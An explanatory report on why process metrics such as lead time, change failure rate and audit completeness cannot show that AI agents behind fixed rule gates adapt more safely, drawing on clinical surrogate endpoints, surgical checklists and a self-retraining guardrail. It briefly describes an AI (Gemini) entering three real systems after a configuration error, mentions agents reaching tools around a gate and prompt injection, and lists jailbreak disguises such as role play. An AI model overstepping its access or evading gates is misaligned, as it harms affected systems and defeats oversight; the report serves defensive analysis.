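# Why process metrics alone cannot show that fixed-gate AI systems adapt more safely

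## Fixed gates, adaptive agents and the claim about safer adaptation

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions and carrying them out with tools, such as querying a database, sending an email or issuing a refund. The same agent can take different steps on two runs of the same task, and nobody can list in advance everything it will try. Many organisations therefore put a layer of ordinary software between the agent and its tools. This layer checks each action the agent proposes against written rules, then allows or blocks it. A fixed gate is a layer of this kind that sits outside the agent, applies its rules deterministically and changes only when people change the rules.

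Large software companies now offer such gates. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released one for general use in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can write its rules without touching the agent's code. A month later, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced an open-source gate with an engine that intercepts every action before it runs, usually in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

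An example rule in the AWS documentation is a single "permit" statement that allows the user "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500. The gate blocks anything that no rule permits, so it allows a refund of $499 but blocks one of $500. A persuasive email from the customer does not change the decision, because the rule has no input for it.

That last property is the main reason for putting the rules outside the agent. A language model does not reliably separate data from commands, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor that cannot be responsible for enforcing its own limits. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, makes the same point in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI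 agents say and start watching what they do*. Assaraf's example is a 2026 incident in which a configuration error in a security test gave Google's Gemini internet access, and it entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped.

### Why the gate should be deterministic

Deterministic means that the same input always produces the same decision. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, set out the case for insisting on this. They treat each rule as a function π(A, P, s*, Σ) with four inputs:

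- A, the agent's identity
- P, the path of steps it has taken so far in the task
- s*, the action it now proposes
- Σ, a shared record covering all the organisation's agents

The output is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the action would violate the rule. The refund rule depends only on A and s*, and its output is always 0 or 1. A rule against leaking data also depends on the path, because sending an email after reading a customer database may be a leak, even though each action is harmless alone. When several rules apply, the engine combines their scores as v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. If the violations are independent, v is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. For example, scores of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.6. The engine then lets the action pass, pauses it for a correction or a human decision, or blocks it.

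The scores may express uncertainty about the action, but the same four inputs must always yield the same score. Kaptein and colleagues want this so that someone can check the decision later. If a gate could return different decisions for identical inputs, an auditor could not tell from a log entry whether the rules required a block or chance produced it. With a deterministic gate, the auditor can rerun the rules on the stored inputs and see whether the decision is the same. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a gate for company agents, gives this "replay determinism" as the main reason to keep generative models out of the enforcement layer. The replay works only with the version of the rules in force at the time, so the log has to include that version too.

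None of this makes a rule correct. If the refund limit should be $50 but the rule allows $400, the gate will approve a $400 refund every time, and every auditor will reproduce the approval. Kaptein and colleagues also concede that an agent that can write and run its own code may reach a tool without passing through the gate. They assume that the environment routes every tool call through the gate, which engineers have to ensure by other means.

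### Who adapts when the gate does not

A gate that never learns still goes out of date as fraudsters change their methods, the law changes, and the agent gets new tools. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that the vendor of a gate cannot list the types of action it will have to judge, since each customer defines its own tools. Its remedy is a loop in which the gate refuses an action it has no definition for, an operator sees the refusal and writes the definition, and rules can then cover that action.

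*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a more formal routine for a related kind of filter. Staff refine a copy of the policy, never the active version, and test it on examples they did not use to refine it. An independent human reviewer must approve the copy before it goes live. Kaptein and colleagues add a trial stage in which a new rule first runs in a flag-only mode, scoring real actions without blocking any.

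A system with a fixed gate adapts through people, who notice that a rule is wrong or missing, decide on a change, test it and put it into force. This rule-update process can go wrong. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, except for limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders above 200. This loosens the rule, even though adding a condition looks like tightening it. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which did not qualify for the discount before, now gets it. AWS has a tool that detects such differences mathematically and reports the new version as more permissive, but a person has to judge whether the shop wanted that change.

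The rival design is an adaptive agent, an AI system whose later behaviour changes as its own experience alters its memory, tools, workflows or weights (the model's numerical parameters). Some engineers distrust this design. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) warns of "uncontrolled policy drift" and requires human review before any lesson the system draws becomes standing guidance.

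Others think the human process is dangerous because it is slow. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, argue that new attacks appear within days, so a static defence is always out of date. Their own safety filter, which retrains itself in live use, adapted to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human effort. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. The filter is a trained classifier, so these figures do not apply directly to a gate with written rules, though the concern about slowness might.

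The two designs can also be combined. A company can place an adaptive agent behind a fixed gate, and *VEPA* (2026) describes a guardrail whose formal rules change in response to feedback during use. This report does not count that guardrail as a fixed gate because its rules can change without people changing them.

### Measuring the update process

A process metric measures how people or machines do their work, for example how fast they change a rule or how well they document the change. An outcome metric measures the resulting harm or benefit, such as harmful actions per million actions. A system can do perfectly on one and badly on the other. Assaraf notes that an agent can return only 200s, the web status code for success, while making terrible decisions.

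Two of the three process metrics in the dispute over gates come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that has studied how companies build and release software since 2014. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, recounts how they arose. The first study set out to link the performance of IT teams to the performance of their companies, and for that it needed numbers on the IT side. It tried four:

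- how often a team releases changes
- how long a change takes to reach users
- how long the team needs to recover from a failure
- what share of changes fail

In that first year, the researchers left the failure share out of the index because it did not correlate well enough with the other three metrics. It came back in 2015 as a measure of stability, alongside measures of throughput. In 2023 the programme narrowed the recovery measure to failures caused by a software change, so a power cut in a data centre no longer counts. The set has had five metrics since 2024.

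For a gate, lead time is the time between committing a change and the change taking effect. To commit a change is to save it in version control, the system that keeps every version of the code or the rules. Change failure rate is the share of changes that need immediate repair or reversal after release. This measure comes from software delivery but is already used for rule enforcement. AWS's *Metrics for automated compliance and guardrails* lists it among ways to judge automated controls and calculates it as failed changes divided by all changes, times 100.

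Audit completeness, which is not a DORA metric, is the share of decisions or rule changes for which every required record exists. *GovOps* (Schwartz, 2025), a list of performance indicators for the open-source Janssen Project, defines it more loosely as logged actions divided by total agent actions, with a target of 100%. Under that definition, any action with a log entry counts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates whether an action is logged from whether the entry is useful. Its action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and its record fidelity is the share of required fields that survive in each entry. The stricter definition of audit completeness requires both. An entry showing that an agent called a database, but not what it asked or what came back, raises the coverage rate but is nearly useless for reconstructing what happened.

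In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey presents the DORA figures as measures of the outcomes of the delivery process. That is fair for a team whose job is to ship changes, but for a bank customer whose money has been stolen, how quickly and cleanly the bank changes its rules is a matter of process.

### The claim, step by step

A hypothetical bank has a payment agent that carries out 12 million actions a year behind a fixed gate. Over the year, staff make 40 updates to the gate's rules, typically in response to a new fraud. For example, when thieves start sending invoices in a known supplier's name with a new account number, staff add a rule that holds any large payment to an account the supplier has not used before. The median lead time for an update is 2 days. Staff had to reverse one failed update, so the change failure rate is 2.5%. The bank logs every decision in full,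 so audit completeness is 100%.

The alternative is an agent that does the same work without a gate and adapts through its own memory. It keeps notes on how earlier payments turned out and reads them before making new ones. After a few bad invoices, its notes may lead it to query changed account numbers. Nobody committed or released this new behaviour, and the agent may have changed slightly with each of several thousand notes. It therefore has no lead time to measure and no list of updates in which to count failures.

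The bank's figures look good next to that blank. A defender of the gate could build the following argument on them:

1. The gate changes only through updates that people approve.
2. Those updates score well on lead time, change failure rate and audit completeness.
3. Good scores mean that needed changes arrive in time and rarely do harm.
4. Adaptive agents score worse on these measures, or nobody can score them at all.
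5. So systems with a fixed gate adapt more safely.

Nobody seems to have defended all five steps in print. Different people hold different parts of the argument, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them. The stated policy in *Persona Guardrail* is that humans approve every change (premise 1). Schwartz states a version of premise 2 as targets rather than results: fewer than 2% of policy changes should fail a test against past decisions, and 95% of the enforcement points should be running a standard release within four hours.

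The closest claim to premise 4 is in Akhtyamov (2026), *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, a study of agents that help banks decide on credit. Akhtyamov argues that a supervisor expects a change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to reverse it, and that an update to a model's weights naturally has none of these. Yet Akhtyamov denies that self-modification is unsafe in general, and would let agents rewrite their own instructions and tool logic as long as each edit passes a recorded test. This conclusion concerns which changes a supervisor can review, and is much weaker than step 5.

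Premise 3, the step from good scores to timely and harmless changes, has the least support, but the argument fails without it. It relies on the three metrics as surrogates, which are measures people use in place of an outcome because they believe the measures predict effects on it. Harvey reports that the DORA metrics predict better organisational performance and the well-being of team members, neither of which measures how often an agent harms people.

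Most of the objections apply to this same premise. Lead time starts when someone commits a change, so it leaves out the weeks before the bank noticed the fake invoices. Change failure rate covers only changes that someone made, and counts them as failures only if they needed quick repair. A log can be complete even if the decisions it records are wrong. All three metrics leave out rule changes that nobody made, even if the bank loses money because it lacks a rule or refuses honest payments under an old rule that someone should have relaxed. The bank's scores could be the same whether its 12 million actions included a dozen wrongful payments or 12,000.

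The other premises are stronger but can still be challenged. The premise that people approve every update is nearly true by definition, so a critic can only question the value of a hurried reviewer's approval. Whether the updates score well is a factual question for each organisation, but organisations can overrate their own performance. Harvey warns that teams start to game these metrics when managers turn them into goals. If the bank split each of its updates into five smaller ones and still had a single failure, its change failure rate would drop from 2.5% to 0.5% with no benefit to anyone.

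The claim about adaptive agents treats a missing score as if it were a worse one, but only a worse score would be evidence of anything. Adaptive agents can be scored. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which engineers freeze an agent's proposed update, test it on fresh data against margins fixed beforehand, and adopt it only if it passes. An agent under this procedure has change events, which are discrete, recorded alterations that someone can later judge a success or a failure. The bank's memory agent has no change events because of how its builders designed it.

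The last objection is that the conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. Premise 3 lets us infer safe adaptation from good scores, but it does not cover systems with poor scores or none, so it cannot show that one design adapts more safely than the other. To show that, someone has to count harmful actions per million under both designs, on similar work. According to Harvey's own guidance, it is misleading to compare even ordinary delivery metrics between very different applications. If the memory agent made fewer harmful payments than the gated one, without refusing more honest ones, it would be the safer of the two, despite the gate's 40 well-documented updates.

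## When a process measure is evidence about harm

The bank could settle the matter by counting harmful payments, but the counts arrive late and are hard to compare. Hospitals have had this problem for much longer. Deaths after surgery are rare and depend heavily on how ill the patients were, and counting them comes too late to help the people who died. Hospitals therefore also measure what their staff do, such as whether they give patients antibiotics on time. Researchers have argued for sixty years about when such measures are evidence about patients' health.

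Much of that argument uses a framework of structure, process and outcome that the physician Avedis Donabedian published in 1966. *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?*, a review of hospital care, describes structure as the resources and policies behind care, such as staffing and training. Donabedian expected good structures to promote good processes, and good processes to lead to better outcomes. In the bank, the gate and the staff who maintain it are structure, the 40 updates are process, and stolen money and refused honest payments are outcomes.

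Donabedian thought process was weaker evidence than outcome. *Global elective breast- and colorectal cancer surgery performance backlogs* quotes his view that judgements of process are "less stable and less final" than judgements of outcome. For example, a hospital may score perfectly for giving a treatment that later research finds useless. The score is then no longer evidence of good care, but the hospital's record of how many patients survived is still accurate.

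### What a surrogate has to do

Drug researchers have the most exact account of when one measure can stand in for another. The true endpoint of a trial is what the patient cares about, such as survival. A trial that counts deaths can take years and thousands of patients, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint that changes sooner, such as tumour growth.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give the conditions that follow from this. They use the hazard λ(t), the rate at which the true endpoint occurs at time t among people who have not yet reached it. Z is the treatment a patient receives and S is the patient's surrogate measurement. In slightly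 simplified notation, the two main conditions are:

- λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S). Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the risk.
- λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t). The surrogate does tell us something about the risk.

Prentice also required that any effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the true endpoint.

The second condition requires only that the surrogate predict the outcome, which many measures do, but the first is much harder to meet. In the bank's case, Z is the design (gate or memory agent), S is the set of process scores, and the true endpoint is a wrongful payment. The first condition implies that any two payment systems with the same lead time, change failure rate and audit completeness have the same risk of wrongful payments, whatever their design. That is hard to believe, because one bank may have started with better rules than another. The memory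 agent also has no lead time to put into the formula.

Few real surrogates can pass such a strict test. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, considers Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Later, less strict methods pool many trials and measure how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Weir and Taylor describe one such measure, R²-trial, which is the share of the variation in the effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. A companion measure, R²-individual, does the same for individual patients.

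*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which concerns cancer trials, reports that proposed surrogates usually do well at the level of patients but less often at the level of trials. Patients with small tumours may live longer than patients with large ones under any treatment, but a drug that shrinks tumours may still not lengthen anyone's life.

The same gap could exist for gates. Suppose that banks with short lead times lose less money to fraud. That would be a correlation between banks, like the correlation between patients. The defender of the gate needs to show that banks lose less after they shorten their lead times, and how much less. Even showing this would not be conclusive. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a simulation of cancer-screening trials, found that an invalid surrogate can still correlate with deaths across trials.

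### A surrogate that improved while patients died

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) exposed the best-known failure of a surrogate. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged that nobody knew whether the drugs also prevented deaths, though it seemed reasonable to expect that they would.

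The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and enrolled only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. So judged by the surrogate, the drugs worked on the patients who took them. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The drugs raised the number of deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which they should have prevented, from 16 on placebo to 43, and the researchers could not explain why.

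Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox: the treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways in which it can arise. All of them could happen at the bank:

1. The treatment also harms people by a route that bypasses the surrogate. The bank cuts its lead time from two days to two hours by dropping the second reviewer. New fraud rules arrive sooner, but more of them contain mistakes that let thieves through.
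2. Something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Rich banks can afford both fast updates and good fraud investigators, and the investigators are the ones who prevent the thefts. A poorer bank that pays for faster updates by dismissing its investigators will lose more money.
3. The surrogate improves for some cases and the outcome for others. Staff speed up the many minor updates to rules on office supplies, which lowers the median lead time, while the few updates that matter for supplier fraud get slower.

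All of this could happen without anyone at the bank cheating. The figures would be accurate, and lead time would really have fallen.

### The surgical checklist

A checklist is closer to a gate than a heart drug is, because people have to put its rules into practice. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics, and a count of sponges and needles.

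*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The researchers also recorded six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

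On those totals, the process score looks like a good guide to harm. The figures for each hospital are less tidy:

| Hospital | All six steps done, before | After | Any complication, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
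| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Complications fell most at hospital 5, whose process score was zero in both phases. The scores rose most at hospitals 2 and 8, where complications fell by only 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Each hospital contributed only a few hundred patients to each phase, and the fall in complications was statistically significant at just three of the eight, so chance explains some of the mismatch. Haynes and colleagues also could not measure how often teams held the introductions and briefings that the checklist requires, and these may have produced much of the improvement.

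The score counted a patient only if staff had done all six steps. After the checklist was introduced, staff at Hospital 5 recorded no objective airway checks, so none of its patients counted. Yet the share of patients there who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Earlier research had shown that timely antibiotics prevent such infections. A measure of that step alone would have shown the improvement that the combined score missed.

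The government of Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale, announcing that from July 2010 hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used one. Every hospital adopted a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one ending three months before the checklist was introduced and the other starting three months after. There were 109,341 operations in the earlier periods and 106,370 in the later ones.

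The hospitals reported using a checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and the provincial figure was at least 98% after that. But adjusted mortality fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change, and complications fell only from 3.86% to 3.82%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped to develop the checklist and co-wrote the study of eight hospitals, replied in *When checklists work and when they don't*. Gawande argued that the Ontario study was too small to detect a fall in deaths, partly because a fifth of the operations were eye surgery, which is almost never fatal, and that it measured results too early, after a mandate with no team training. Above all, Gawande did not believe the compliance figures. British hospitals had also claimed almost universal adoption, but observers found that teams followed the critical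 elements in 9% of cases.

The complaint about size is partly right. In the Ontario study, the odds ratio for death after the checklist was introduced, compared with before, was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The data are therefore compatible with a fall in the odds of up to a fifth, which would be well worth having, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found. The complaint about timing is weaker, since Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

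Critics of the checklist think the early results were implausibly good. Hospitals may perform better simply because they know researchers are watching, as both research teams acknowledged. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 BMJ debate, Urbach and a fellow surgeon, Justin Dimick, added that many of the favourable studies suffer from selection bias. At one Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had less than half the odds of dying. But a team may skip the checklist because the patient is bleeding to death, in which case the missing ticks result from the danger rather than cause it.

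Haynes and Gawande answered with evidence from South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training around the checklist, and did not fall elsewhere in the state. Urbach and Dimick cited the same programme as evidence for their side, because mortality across the state did not change and the hospitals that finish a demanding programme are probably unusual. Both readings are reasonable. The one published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and the critics dispute even the result on complications.

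Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety, took a view between the two. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he said that Ontario had wrongly treated the checklist as simple. He said its real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which a mandate cannot do without training and support.

This disagreement hardly matters for the use of process scores, because on either account an official who saw only Ontario's 98% compliance figure would have expected a much larger benefit than the province got. Either the checklist saves lives when used properly and the figure gave a false picture of how teams were using it, or teams did use it properly and the figure was accurate but a poor guide to deaths.

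Compliance records can greatly overstate actual compliance. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed 47%. In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several hospital staff said that people marked the checklist as complete when it was not. Both studies are small, and neither shows how large the error was in Ontario.

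Public reporting may have made the figures a worse guide to safety. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Before hospitals have to publish the figure, the teams that tick the boxes are mostly the teams that hold the conversation. Afterwards, the easiest way to raise the figure is to tick the boxes without holding the conversation. The link between ticks and safety then weakens, even if every nurse who fills in the form believes it is roughly right.

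### Safety management in aviation

Airlines collect a lot of data, so aviation might seem a better place to find process scores that work. Regulators require an airline to run a safety management system, a set of routines for reporting hazards, assessing risks and checking that the remedies work. Airlines count these activities, such as audits or risk assessments per year, and often treat more activity as a sign of more safety.

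Kaspers, Karanikas and colleagues tested that assumption in 2017 with data from seven European airlines. They looked for a consistent relation between the amount of safety-management activity and safety outcomes such as incidents, but found few associations, some of which contradicted each other.

Seven airlines are too few to show that the activity is useless. Outcome figures in aviation can also mislead, because an airline that encourages its pilots to report everything may record more incidents than a careless one. Still, the expected relation did not appear in an industry with decades of practice at measuring safety, so a young industry such as AI agents can hardly assume it.

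### The case for measuring process

Outcomes are not always the better measure. Lilford and colleagues, who study the quality of health care, argue that process measures are better for judging hospitals, first because they are fairer. A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths than its neighbour even if its care is better, and statistical adjustment never removes the whole difference. Whether staff gave the right drug depends much less on how sick the patients were.

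Process measures can also be far more sensitive than outcome measures. Suppose a drug is known to cut the risk of death from 10% to 8%, and one hospital gives it to 90% of the patients who need it while another gives it to only 60%. Their death rates will be 8.2% and 8.8%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the gap in treatment with good probability takes records of about 30 patients from each hospital, while detecting the gap in deaths takes about 34,000 from each. A manager who insists on outcomes will not learn about the worse hospital for years, and in the meantime many of its patients will go without the drug. The manager can also see from the process measure that the hospital needs to give the drug to more patients.

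This argument is correct within its limits, and it applies even more strongly to AI agents. Some of the harms people most want to prevent may happen once in many millions of actions, or may be so severe that nobody would accept waiting to count them.

The argument holds only if someone has already established that the process prevents the harm. In the example, trials have shown that the drug saves lives, so a hospital need not prove it again with data on its own patients' deaths. Some of the bank's measures also meet this condition, such as the share of known fraudulent accounts that its gate blocks, since money that never leaves the bank cannot reach the thief. The median lead time of all rule changes does not obviously meet it, because it includes changes to rules that have no effect on theft.

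UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, makes this condition explicit. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard ties each safety performance indicator to a claim in that argument and gives the indicator a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, and the manufacturer has to fix the vehicle or revise the argument.

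For the bank, one claim might be that no more than five customers lose money to any new type of invoice fraud before a rule stops it, with the number of victims of each new type as the indicator. Another might be that staff put a rule in place within 48 hours of the first confirmed report, in which case engineers would have to justify in the safety case why 48 hours is short enough. A dashboard can show a median lead time of 2 days without any such justification. The method does not guarantee a sound argument, since an engineer can leave out a claim or choose a lax threshold, but it lets critics see what the number is supposed to prove.

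In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on the safety of AI agents, Qi, Li and colleagues recommend using outcome metrics, such as task success and catastrophic risk, together with process metrics, such as how often an agent violates its constraints and how much of its activity the logs cover. They recommend both because an agent works through many steps, and a small early error can grow into a serious one. An agent may also reach a good result by a dangerous route, which a count of bad results would miss.

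That is a good reason to watch how an agent behaves, but it does not apply to every process metric. A constraint violation is something the agent did, often one step away from harm. Lead time and change failure rate measure the work of the people who edit the rules, and that work protects customers only if the new rule addresses the real danger, catches the harmful payments and lets the honest ones pass.

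### Three checks

The medical evidence suggests three questions to ask of any process measure before treating it as evidence about harm:

1. Is there a causal link? Someone should be able to set out the steps by which a better score leads to less harm, and to say what else changes when people improve the score. In CAST the steps looked convincing, but the drugs also did something that nobody had foreseen, so a plausible story is not enough.
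2. Has anyone shown the link in this setting? The checklist went with far fewer deaths in eight hospitals that had committed themselves to it, but not across a province under a mandate. For a gate, the relevant evidence would be harm before and after a change in the score, in organisations whose agents do similar work.
3. Does the link survive when the measure becomes a target? The answer depends on whether there is a cheaper way to raise the score than by reducing harm, and on whether anyone checks the score independently, as the researchers with the video cameras did.

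## Lead time and how long people are exposed to a danger

A rule against fake invoices protects the bank's customers sooner if it takes effect sooner, but the bank's median lead time of 2 days only counts the time after an engineer commits the rule. Before that, thieves try a new trick, somebody eventually notices a loss, and an investigator confirms that it is a new kind of fraud and not a clerical error. A manager then decides on a rule, and an engineer writes and tests it.

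Customers are at risk for the whole of that period. The exposure window is the time from the first appearance of a danger to the moment when an effective rule against it is in force. If the danger does harm at a steady rate, then:

expected harm = harmful events per day × average severity × exposure window

Suppose the fake invoices cause 5 harmful transfers a day. Somebody notices on day 30, a manager chooses a rule on day 37, an engineer commits it on day 40, and it takes effect on day 42. That makes 5 × 42 = 210 harmful transfers. At an average loss of $2,000, customers lose $420,000.

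| Step | Days | Harmful transfers | Prevented by halving the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first fraud to notice | 30 | 150 | 75 |
| From notice to decision | 7 | 35 | 17.5 |
| From decision to commit | 3 | 15 | 7.5 |
| From commit to rule in force (lead time) | 2 | 10 | 5 |

Shortening the window by a day prevents five thefts, whichever part of the window is shortened. Lead time matters little here only because it accounts for 2 of the 42 days, so even an instant release would prevent just 10 of the 210 thefts.

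It can still be reasonable to work on lead time first, because engineers know how to speed up a release, but nobody can schedule the discovery of an unknown fraud. If cutting a day from the release takes a week of work and cutting a day from detection takes a year, the bank should start with the release, though it will very soon have no more days to cut there.

The formula simplifies real life in two ways. First, thieves who find a trick that works tend to use it more. If the thefts grew steadily from zero and still came to 210 over the 42 days, about 10 would happen on the final day. Halving the lead time would then prevent 10 thefts instead of 5, and halving the time to notice would prevent about 123 instead of 75. Delay is worse for customers in this case, but the time to notice is still by far the larger part of the delay.

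Second, the window closes only when a rule works. Suppose the new rule holds large payments to unfamiliar accounts, and the thieves respond by splitting payments into small ones. If staff need another 10 days to introduce a better rule, the window lasts 52 days. Both updates may have had a lead time of 2 days, in which case the bank's median lead time would not change.

Organisations report lead time anyway because version-control and release systems record both of its timestamps automatically. No system records the day a danger began, so the bank can find that date only by learning what to look for and then searching old payments for the first fake invoice.

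### What Sangfor's 16 hours cover

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has unusually detailed figures on how fast a safety filter can adapt. Its guardrail is a small language model that labels conversations with a chatbot as harmful or benign. Sangfor's security team used to label examples of each new threat by hand, retrain the model, look at its mistakes and repeat these steps until the results were good enough. The team could handle three or four new threats a month.

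Ming and colleagues, two of whom work at Sangfor, describe the automated system that took over most of this work in April 2026. One round has four steps:

1. The security team confirms a threat and prepares a description with at least 30 examples, which takes about 2 hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmful and half benign, in about 5 hours.
3. Software checks these examples in about 3 hours. It keeps all those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
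4. The system trains a new version on everything collected so far, in about 6 hours.

That adds up to the 16 hours in the study's headline figure. Two of the six rounds that the study follows closely needed another training stage of about 8 hours, which gives the upper figure of 24 hours.

The researchers score each version by F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed threats. F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), multiplied here by 100, where TP is the number of harmful conversations correctly flagged, FP the number of benign ones wrongly flagged and FN the number of harmful ones missed. A new version qualifies for release only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

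The table gives the scores for the six threats. The last column shows a rival filter from *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) that also retrains itself.

| New threat | Sangfor's original guardrail | After the update for this threat | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests disguised in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 18.8 |
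| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 86.4 |
| Requests disguised as role play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

These large improvements extend beyond Sangfor's own traffic. On three test sets that the researchers built from published attacks, the final version scored between 92 and 97. The updates also helped honest users. The original guardrail caught 97% of harmful role-play requests, but only by also flagging 67% of benign ones. After the update, it caught 98% and wrongly flagged under 2%. During an exposure window, a filter can therefore also turn away honest users.

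The 16 hours start when the security team begins to confirm a threat that somebody has already noticed, and end when the retrained model reaches its final score, before the release review. The figure therefore covers only the middle of the exposure window and is not a lead time.

How much the faster routine shortens exposure depends on how long a threat circulates before anyone notices it, which the study did not measure. If that takes 30 days, cutting the work from 40–90 hours to 16–24 hours shortens the total exposure by 2% to 9%. If it takes one day, the same change shortens it by 25% to 65%.

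Eliminating the queue is a further benefit that hours per threat do not measure. From April to June 2026, 15 threats needed an update, about twice as many as the security team could have handled in that time. Under the old routine, seven or more would still have been waiting at the end of June. People know about a queued threat, but nobody is fixing it, and lead time does not include this delay either because nobody has committed anything yet. For Sangfor, eliminating the queue may well have mattered more than the hours saved on each threat.

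The system closed 14 of the 15 threats by itself. The security team took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after two failed attempts. The 93% success rate covers only the threats that somebody noticed. If another 15 got through unnoticed, the true rate would be 47%, but the study would report the same figures.

Ming and colleagues explain how the team learns of threats. For disguised requests, staff collect customer reports, run their own test attacks, and read research papers and security forums. They learn of new harmful subjects mainly from customers, such as a bank that complained about gambling requests.

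The system also searches for new subjects automatically. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its average distance from the 10 most similar training examples. It groups the most distant conversations into clusters and passes each cluster to the security team once it reaches 30 conversations.

The threshold of 30 keeps the team from reacting to noise, but it delays detection. A danger that produces 5 such conversations a day takes six days to reach the threshold, and one that produces a single conversation a week takes about seven months. A customer's complaint could reveal either sooner, but if nobody complained about the rarer danger, people would be exposed to it for more than half a year before the 16 hours began.

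### The updates that AdaptiveGuard never made

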